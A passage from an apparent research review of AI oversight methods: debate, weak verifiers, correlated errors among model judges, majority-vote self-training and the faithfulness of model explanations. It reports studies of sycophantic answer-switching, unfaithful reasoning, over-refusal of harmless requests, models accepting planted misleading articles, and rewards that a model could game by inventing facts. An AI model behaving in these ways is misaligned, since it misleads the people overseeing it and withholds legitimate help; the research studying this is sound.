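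The right comparison depends on what the developer is worried about. Assigned consultancy resembles a model that may be trying to mislead the judge, while open consultancy resembles one that is usually right and makes honest mistakes. But if the judge simply believes the usually right model, she will never catch its mistakes, and training will reward them.

The choice of score matters for the same reason. In the example of open consultancy, the judge who always agrees would be right 75% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because she never identifies a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues' debates beat open consultancy on macro-F1, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who had read both sides were also more accurate when the model was wrong. So debate may help most when the model is wrong and the judge needs help, even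 where average accuracy hardly changes.

### Writing for a weaker reader

A developer can also reward a model for arguments that a weaker reader can check. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and a weaker one tries to tell whether they are right. Kirchner and colleagues trained models with such games over several rounds in 2024. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this also made the solutions easier to check for people with little time. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training is meant to produce clear reasoning, not true conclusions.

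Later work also uses the verifier after training. Amit and colleagues (2025) trained models to convince a fixed verification program each time they answer a question. Zhang and colleagues put a person in the verifier's place and allow for that person's mistakes. For example, a conference organiser checking a model's schedule for conflicts can compare randomly chosen requirements with the records. She accepts the schedule after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure.

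More checks make her less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one by mistake. If she carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, a good schedule is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks (0.95¹⁰). Smaller checks help if they are easy enough to reduce her error rate. Zhang and colleagues tried a related procedure with language models in both roles. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some tasks and pairs of models. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

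## Whether agreement shows truth or a shared mistake

Most of the methods described so far rely on agreement at some point. TASTE keeps labels that other researchers tend to share, peer prediction rewards answers that help to predict other answers, and internal coherence maximization searches for labels that fit together. Qiu and colleagues also count a formal version of debate as a search for coherent answers. The case for agreement is that a question has many wrong answers but only one right one, so parties who agree have probably found it. Critics reply that parties with the same training make the same mistakes.

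Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If four of them always copy the fifth, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they copy on half of the questions, the majority is right about 77% of the time, which is the average of the rates with and without copying.

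| | Majority is right | Judges are unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| Copying on half of the questions | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| Always copying | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Copying does the most damage to unanimous verdicts, which people trust most. A developer without gold labels can see only the middle column, where copying looks like an improvement.

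### How far models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap may have nothing to do with shared training, because exam questions often include one tempting wrong option that independent students would choose too. Whatever the cause, a vote fails when too many models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%, although 98.4%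 of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than independent models with the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them. If another pair with the same accuracy agrees on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups were more similar. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even after accounting for shared developers and designs.

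This doesn't mean that capable models share more mistakes in total, because they also make fewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

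If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both accept 8.2% of false claims, so the second model misses 41% of the first one's errors. If each accepts 5% and the correlation is 0.5, both accept only 2.6%, but the second model misses 53% of the first one's errors. As models improve, a second model may therefore have fewer errors to catch but catch a smaller share of them.

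The same formula shows why choosing a checker from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, mainly with simple classifiers that read each model's internal numbers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula, if both models have a 20% error rate, the same drop in correlation lowers the share from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

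Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

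9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The result never exceeds 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges with this correlation a developer adds. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with similar accuracy. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimity was therefore a useful sign of a correct answer, but unanimous independent judges would have been almost certain to be right. The correct answer here was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a third of the sentences were those people disagreed about most, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings that most people did not choose.

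Correlations between pairs of models can't show how well the whole group will do. Suppose three models answer four questions. In the first case, all three miss one question, and each model alone misses one of the others. In the second, all three get one question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both cases, every model misses two questions and every pair has one miss in common. But the majority is right on three questions in the first case and only one in the second.

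In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted the problems that every model in a group missed. All 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about eight such problems. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 17, which would also make every model appear wrong. Groups of less similar models still did better than groups of more similar ones when their members were equally good.

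### Judges that favor answers like their own

A judge with the same misconception as the model it is grading will accept the model's mistake. Kim and colleagues had models act as judges, using each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it gave credit for mistakes they had in common. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. On a superhuman task, every judge may fail to recognize right answers for the same reason.

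Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

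Other researchers had found that models favor their own output when they act as judges. Some leaderboards try to avoid this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't enough, because a judge also favors other models that make similar mistakes.

Similarity can also limit what a model learns from a weaker supervisor. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of small models and found that students improved more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A supervisor that makes different mistakes from the student also gets some questions right that the student gets wrong.

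### Rewarding the majority answer

A developer with only one model can ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 such answers, with 50 per question in each run. The most common answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the link was weak. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

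Test-time reinforcement learning uses this agreement as a reward. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. They trained each model on the test questions without giving it the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on two sets of maths problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA.

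| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Rewarding a model's most common answer can work even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 42 and the model's eight attempts give 17, 17, 3, 8, 25, 60, 71 and 99. The two 17s wrongly earn a reward, but the other six answers are also wrong and correctly earn nothing, so six of the eight rewards are right. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, the most common answer was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. If six attempts instead give 17 and two give 42, all eight rewards are wrong, because the 17s earn a reward and the 42s don't.

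The method therefore depends on the model's mistakes being scattered. This may be why it worked so much better on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options. Ding's results fit this explanation, since agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. Some of the improvement in maths may also have come from better answering habits rather than better reasoning. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and wrote about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Afterwards it solved 71.2% and wrote about 620.

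With longer training on more problems, the gains disappear. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

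He and colleagues explain this with a formula. If the majority answer has probability p, fully optimising the reward for one round raises that probability to

pk/(pk + 1 − p)

where k is a number greater than 1 that depends on how far the training lets the model move. With k = 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67% after one round and 86% after two. Real training moves only part of this distance in each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. The researchers conclude that training helps when the model's initial confidence matches its correctness and does harm when it doesn't.

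Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities. They then chose 32 problems on which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to these problems, yet its scores on other maths tests rose. Such training could therefore improve a maths model without helping anyone find the answers to those 32 problems.

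*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework predicts when labels chosen by majority vote will be reliable. A check from outside the model can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round until a tool check corrects it. This works for arithmetic, but a developer with an open research question may have no such tool.

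### Many consistent answers, one true set

A model's answers can agree perfectly with one another and still be wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of ten yes-or-no questions to decide which answer to label true, and labels the other false. The labels will pass every negation check, because the two answers to each question always get opposite labels, but only one of the 1,024 possible sets of labels is entirely right.

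Farquhar and colleagues made the general argument in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) by analyzing contrast-consistent search, a method that looks inside a model for a feature that takes opposite values on a claim and its negation. Truth is such a feature, but so is whether a physicist in 1880 would have agreed with the claim. They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency requirement just as well as truth does. In practice, the method may find whichever feature is most prominent.

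Gorbett and colleagues find a similar limit for agreement between two models. They show each model a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. On three sets of questions about short texts, the typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37%, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. The method misses cases where both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", because their answers are consistent and, without labels, look the same as agreement on the truth.

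The best answer to Farquhar and colleagues is to require that labels predict one another as well as being consistent, as internal coherence maximization does. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, this favors labels with a short description. Labels set by 1,000 coin tosses take about 1,000 bits to describe, while a rule such as "label the true answers true" is much shorter for a model that has learned what truth is. The requirement therefore excludes almost all the arbitrary labellings.

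A few short rules remain, though, including "label what most experts believe". This hardly matters for school maths, which people have mostly written about correctly. Where experts are wrong, their writing will be a better guide to their beliefs than to the truth, so the most coherent answers may repeat their mistake.

### Questions that have since been resolved

All of these measurements of overlap use questions that somebody could already answer. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure overlap on questions that nobody could answer yet, such as whether a drug will pass its trial or a conjecture is true. They would record each model's answers and, once the questions were resolved, count how often the models had agreed on a wrong one. They could compare this rate with the rate expected from models of the same accuracy whose errors were independent, and with the same models'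 overlap on ordinary exams.

The test might not need many questions, as long as they are unrelated. Among 20 unanimous verdicts from the five judges in the first example, there would most likely be no mistakes if the judges were independent, but about five if they copied half the time.

Forecasts need a different comparison. If five models each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they all score poorly, but they may all have been right about the odds. Researchers could instead collect the events to which every model gave at least a 90% chance and check whether at least 90% of them happened. They would also have to choose the questions beforehand, because picking out surprising results later would select questions on which everyone was likely to be wrong.

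## Whether a correct answer vouches for the explanation

Once a question resolves, a developer can reward the model for answering correctly. Developers who do this expect good reasoning to follow, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Critics reply that a correct answer can come with an argument that doesn't support it, or with an explanation the model made up afterwards. For example, the forecast about Trump and Iran relied on an out-of-date article and still scored almost perfectly.

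A right answer is stronger evidence of a sound rationale when an unsound one would rarely have led to it. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound, and a sound one leads to the right answer 80% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, an unsound rationale might still lead to the right answer 60% of the time, in which case only 57% of the right answers would have sound rationales (0.40/0.70). If the answer is a name, and an unsound rationale leads to the right one only 5% of the time, the figure is 94% (0.40/0.425).

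A long record of correct answers is better evidence than one correct answer. If a model either always or never reasons soundly, ten right answers in a row on those yes-or-no questions raise the chance that it reasons soundly from 50% to about 95%. Real models are less consistent, so even a model with an excellent record can give some worthless rationales.

### Sixty signs of good and bad reasoning

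Forecasting tournaments let researchers compare many explanations with what happened. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They kept each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 forecasts with rationales.

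The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. "Statistical reasoning", for example, includes using past cases to estimate how often something happens, while "simplification bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simple view. GPT-4o scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each pattern. The researchers then combined the scores into one using LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that add little. They set the weights to predict accuracy and tested them on rationales they hadn't used to set them.

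Some questions are harder than others, so the researchers compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the crowd, meaning the median of the 11 forecasts before it. The combined marker score had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure. When the researchers averaged over a forecaster's whole season, the correlation with accuracy was 0.51. For older methods, which mostly count types of words and phrases, the corresponding correlations were 0.06 and 0.39.

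Luck is the main reason for the difference between 0.19 and 0.51. A forecaster who rightly gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. She scores 0.81 on that one and 0.01 on the others, although her reasoning may have been equally good on all ten. If luck accounts for nine tenths of the variation in scores on single forecasts, and skill for the rest, even a perfect judgment of skill from a rationale would have a correlation of only 0.32 with the score on one forecast, but 0.88 with the average over thirty. The season measure also rewards forecasters for updating their forecasts, unlike the measure for single forecasts.

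Even 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. A forecaster's record in the previous season predicted the next season's accuracy better than the markers did in the same test, with average correlations of 0.70 and 0.55. For single forecasts, the markers did better, at 0.16 compared with 0.13 for the record. A reader who knows nothing about the author can therefore learn something from the rationale, but would usually learn more from a track record if there is one.

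### Which patterns mattered

Agreement between the rationale and the forecast was the pattern with the largest positive weight, both for single forecasts and for whole seasons. This is a simple check of soundness, since a rationale that makes an event sound likely doesn't support a forecast of 5%. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias had the largest negative weights for single forecasts. Over a season, forecasters also did better when they considered timing, such as how many weeks remained before the deadline, and worse when they showed simplification bias or ignored past cases.

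More than 90% of the clearly significant correlations had the sign the researchers predicted. One exception was "wallowing in uncertainty", which they expected to correlate with bad forecasting but correlated with slightly better results over a season. Forecasters used causal reasoning in 77% of their rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%.

GPT-4o saw the forecast probability as well as the rationale, so some of the correlation may come from the probability rather than the writing. For example, if a breezy rationale comes with a 99% forecast, the forecast alone is enough to suggest overconfidence.

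The markers were much more useful for finding weak rationales than for ranking strong ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. In the lowest group, the average Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and in the third lowest it was 0.04 worse. Across the middle three groups it improved by only 0.01, and across the top three by 0.02. The pattern was similar for whole seasons, although in that case the markers still somewhat separated good forecasters from better ones.

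A likely reason is that the markers record how somebody argues, not whether the facts are right. If a forecaster writes that an event will certainly happen and gives only one reason, the mistake is visible in the text. But two forecasters who cite facts with dates and past cases may differ only in whether their facts are true, and GPT-4o had no sources to check them against. The Brier score also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% scores 0.98, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

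### Long explanations get high ratings

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales on a five-point scale, using a checklist from the tournament's training. These raters had already forecast the same questions, so they were familiar with the subject. The comparison used 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each.

The raters' average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. It had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the rationale's word count, although longer rationales didn't come with better forecasts. The raters tended to like concrete facts and dislike gut feelings, and both preferences fitted the results. But they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the most important warning sign in the same rationales. They also disagreed a good deal, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

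The comparison favours the markers in two ways. The raters didn't see the probability, so they couldn't tell whether it fitted the rationale. The markers were also weighted using the results of the first three seasons, while the raters had a checklist of what to look for but no guidance on how much each item mattered.

To see whether the markers worked elsewhere, the researchers applied them with the original weights to 42,809 rationales from a later study. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. It could have learned the outcomes of the first tournament, whose events were all years old. The table gives the correlations with accuracy in both comparisons.

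| Rationales | Measured for | Markers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, last season | Each forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, last season | Each forecaster | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study | Each forecast | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 study | Each forecaster | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Human ratings in the 2025 study did better than the markers for single forecasts, and they still separated good rationales from better ones where the markers hardly did. The raters judged how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts, which may be a more useful question than whether it follows a checklist. But the questions, forecasters and format also differed, so we can't tell what made the ratings better. Length was again the strongest influence on the ratings, with a correlation of 0.53.

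I take these results as moderate support for rewarding outcomes, because people who forecast well tend to argue better. The results give much less support for trusting the rationale behind any single correct forecast.

### Turning the markers into a reward

Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, so a developer could easily afford to use the markers to reward a model during training. I expect this would work badly. The correlations come from tournament forecasters who had no incentive to score well with GPT-4o. A model rewarded this way could learn to mention the deadline, cite a past case and avoid the word "certainly" without forecasting any better. It could also invent a fact, such as a fall in factory orders, because a marker that rewards facts without checking them would reward an invented one.

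Karvetski and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. They also found that forecasters whom the tournament had randomly assigned to training in probability wrote rationales with more statistical reasoning and more facts. So teaching people to reason can raise their marker scores, but this doesn't show that raising the scores directly would improve anyone's reasoning.

Training would also push the rationales towards the top of the scale, where the markers are least informative about accuracy. A developer would do better to use the markers to filter out the worst rationales, and to take the reward from somewhere else. Even the filter depends on known outcomes, because the weights came from forecasts that had resolved. For an open research question, the developer would have to borrow weights from forecasting and hope that the same markers indicate accuracy there.

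### Checking the reasons in hindsight

The markers cannot show whether a forecaster noticed the events that turned out to be important. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, try to measure this by rebuilding the causes of an event after it has happened. An AI agent receives a question that has already resolved and a pretend date, and can search only articles published before that date. The researchers then give it three separate scores:

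- The outcome score is based on whether the answer was right and how good the probability was.
- The evidence score is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a collection gathered after the event.
- The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events, chosen in hindsight, that the agent included in its own diagram of causes.

Two other AI agents produce the material for the last two scores. The first reads articles published up to the resolution date and writes an account of why things turned out as they did. The second turns the account into a graph of dated events, with arrows from cause to effect, and rates how strongly each event influenced the outcome. For example, the graph for whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users by a deadline contains events that made this more or less likely. An agent being scored gets credit for an event only if its description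 is similar to the one in the graph and its date is within seven days of the graph's date.

These graphs are not reliable enough to serve as gold labels. When people checked 492 of the events, they accepted 68%, rejected 23% for factual errors, and couldn't settle the rest. The errors included wrong dates, sources that didn't support the event, and events that apparently never happened. The checkers also didn't review every arrow or importance rating, and these are what make the graph an account of causes.

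The researchers tested six models on 120 questions, leaving out any question that a given model's training data might have covered. The results below are averages over the remaining 525 pairs of models and questions.

| What the agent did | Right answers | Key events recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Answered from memory | 58.7% | |
| Drew a graph from memory | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Searched | 68.8% | |
| Searched and drew a graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |
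| Searched and drew a graph one day before the resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% |

Searching made the answers more accurate, but drawing a graph didn't. Chi and colleagues conclude that drawing graphs does improve the recovery of key events. However, they could measure recovery only for agents that drew graphs, so their table can't show how many key events the other agents considered. Search doubled the recovery rate among agents that drew graphs, but even with search they recovered an average of only about half an event out of five.

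A right answer was weak evidence that an agent had found the key events. Among agents that searched and drew graphs, those that were right had recovered 10.8% of the key events, and those that were wrong had recovered 8.0%. The difference in sources was larger, with 62.6% of the sources behind right answers appearing in the later collection, compared with 48.0% of those behind wrong answers. Without the graph, the difference in sources almost disappeared.

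Hindsight is also a harsh standard for a forecast. The pretend date was usually halfway between when the question opened and when it resolved, so some of the five events may not have happened by then. A forecaster might give a recession a 30% chance because of a likely energy shock that never comes. That could be an excellent reason, but it would probably not appear among the causes of what did happen. The low scores therefore show only that correct answers and this measure of reasoning are barely correlated, not that the agents' reasoning was unsound.

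### Predicting the model instead of the world

A checker can test whether an explanation is faithful without knowing the right answer, because faithfulness depends on what the model did, not on what is true. As in the ferry example, the checker can change the factor the explanation names and see whether the model's answer changes. This works equally well on a forecast or an open research question.

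Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered versions of a question. To measure it, a researcher asks a reader, either a person or another model, to predict those answers first without the explanation and then with it. If the predictions are right 60% of the time without it and 80% with it, the explanation has improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. Without the first measurement, the researcher would credit the explanation for predictions the reader could have got right without it.

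Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They altered the questions, for instance by replacing "all" with "some" or by adding a background fact. Models' explanations of their original answers helped both people and model judges predict the models' answers to the altered questions. The explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted better without them.

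Such gains don't prove that an explanation is faithful. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked models pairs of questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning on the first question raised a judge's success in predicting the exact answer to the second by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's success by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which any competent model would read in a similar way. Only the remaining six points or so could reflect anything specific to Llama.

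The second study also compared reports of which parts of the passage had influenced the answer. A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence gained 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote this kind of evidence more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can measure faithfulness without labels, they can also reward it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this with multiple-choice questions that have only two options:

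1. Add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers answer B, and record the model's reasoning and answer.
2. Ask the same question without the cue and record the answer.
3. Show the reasoning to a second model and have it predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction comes out right.
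5. Train the model towards reasoning that leads to right predictions and away from reasoning that doesn't.

The model has to report when a cue changed its answer, without attributing the answer to a cue that made no difference. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 12% of the cases in which the cue had mattered before it was trained to do this, and 87% afterward, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts put the typical gain at about 35 points on a scale that combines both kinds of success. Asking the model for more faithful or longer reasoning helped much less.

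The trained model might still follow the cue. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. The model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't. The explanation faithfully reports a bad reason, which is useful to someone monitoring the model but doesn't make the answer any better.

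The method worked far less well on more varied changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The second model's predictions improved by about 2 points on these, and on two of the four sets of questions they improved because the answers had become more consistent, not because the reasoning had become more informative. The method also helped little with cues against an answer, such as a fake note marking an option as incorrect. The score for these rose from 53 to 57, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34 to 72. A model can evidently learn to report one kind of influence without learning to report influences in general.

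*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe a whole policy instead of a single answer. A small Llama model states a rule for a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. It separately responds to real requests of that type, and a panel of model judges decides whether the responses follow the rule. Training can then change either the rule or the behaviour to make the two match.

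To test the rules, another model read each one and wrote new requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Before training, Llama refused 36% of these requests, and after its rules had changed to fit its behaviour, it refused 92%. It also answered 99% of the requests that the rules implied it would answer. Changing the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1% to 10%.

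Early versions often produced a rule like "be safe", which almost any response can satisfy. The researchers had to require specific conditions in the rules, add other rewards and use judges with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would interpret a vague rule differently. A reward based on the quality markers could similarly favour remarks that are safe to make about any forecast. More generally, rewarding reasoning for how it looks may make it less honest, because the model can learn to leave out whatever a reader would mark down.

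### Explanations that mislead good readers

Planted cues are convenient because the researcher knows the likely cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead look for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and work out the causes by experiment. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained code containing a function called randomNum. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but its arithmetic didn't produce the range those names suggested. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

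The researchers collected thousands of such cases and used them for two kinds of training. In the first, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular change would alter its behaviour. This ability carried over to conversations from a different source and to planted cues it had never seen in training. In the second, it learned to write a full explanation with the causes and the experiments that supported them. A user would probably prefer this to a yes or no.

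Five models of different abilities tried to predict the effects of changes, with and without the written explanations. The weakest predicted better with the explanations, but the strongest did worse than when they read only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models described specific experiments with great confidence but were often wrong about the results.

The same explanation can help one reader and hurt another. Suppose its predictions are right 65% of the time and readers always follow them. A reader who would have been right 55% of the time without it gains 10 percentage points, while one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 15. This can happen without the explanation becoming less faithful if it sounds more reliable than it is, which a weak reader can't easily notice.

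The results also cast doubt on the idea that a model explains itself through introspection. Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size each learned to predict both its own behaviour and the other's, from equal amounts of data. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The apparent self-knowledge may have been something any model could have learned from the same examples.

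### What a forecaster leaves out

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on a model trained on outcomes, as critics of outcome rewards would want. The model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model whose developers rewarded it for accurate forecasts. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the evidence and looked for changes in both the forecast and the written reasoning.

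Of the 1,303 removals, 460 moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with the same evidence. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

The researchers also used a probe, which uses the numbers inside the model to estimate whether its answer will prove right, much as a trust function does. Its estimate followed the forecast much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.57, and moved in the same direction 84% of the time. It usually moved in the right direction even when the written reasoning hadn't changed.

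The two correlations aren't quite comparable, because the 0.57 covers both the removals and 489 tests with fake articles, while the 0.22 covers only the removals. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, so they could have missed a change to one decisive word. Some 5-point shifts in the forecasts may also have been due to chance, since each forecast was an average of only three attempts. The probe measures the model's confidence but not the reasons for it, so it can show that an article mattered but can't supply the missing explanation.

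Adding evidence gave a very different result. When the researchers inserted a misleading article written by another model, the forecaster adopted the article's claims and cited it on 81% of the questions. It adopted the claims without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. So this model is fairly reliable at disclosing its sources, but it accepts almost any plausible claim. Most of its rationales in this test were faithful but unsound.

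A larger version of the forecaster often seemed to have an answer before it wrote any reasoning. When the researchers made it answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions in the main test, and reasoning first added only 1.9 percentage points to its accuracy. The outcome reward had therefore not made the written argument essential to the forecast. The reasoning could still be accurate, because the model had already read the articles and could have correctly described what it took from them.

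### Comparing rationales that reach the same answer

Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward by starting with three copies of one model. They would train two on the same questions, rewarding one only for outcomes and the other for both outcomes and explanations that help a reader predict the model's behaviour. The third copy would get no further training. The researchers would then compare only the rationales behind right answers, because a more accurate model might otherwise look better simply because it made fewer mistakes.

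Specialists would check each rationale's facts and whether its steps supported the conclusion, without knowing which copy had written it. Other researchers would remove evidence, change the factors the rationale relied on, and see whether the answers changed as the rationale implied. Distinguishing a model that gives sound rationales for 60% of its right answers from one that does so for 70% would take about 180 right answers from each, enough for the difference to equal two standard errors.

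The test should include both yes-or-no questions and questions with many possible answers. If those who reward outcomes are right, the copy trained only on outcomes should give sounder and more faithful rationales than the untrained copy, especially on questions where guessing rarely works. If its accuracy rises but the rationales behind its right answers don't improve, the developer will have to supervise the explanations separately.

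## Whether results carry over from tasks with known answers

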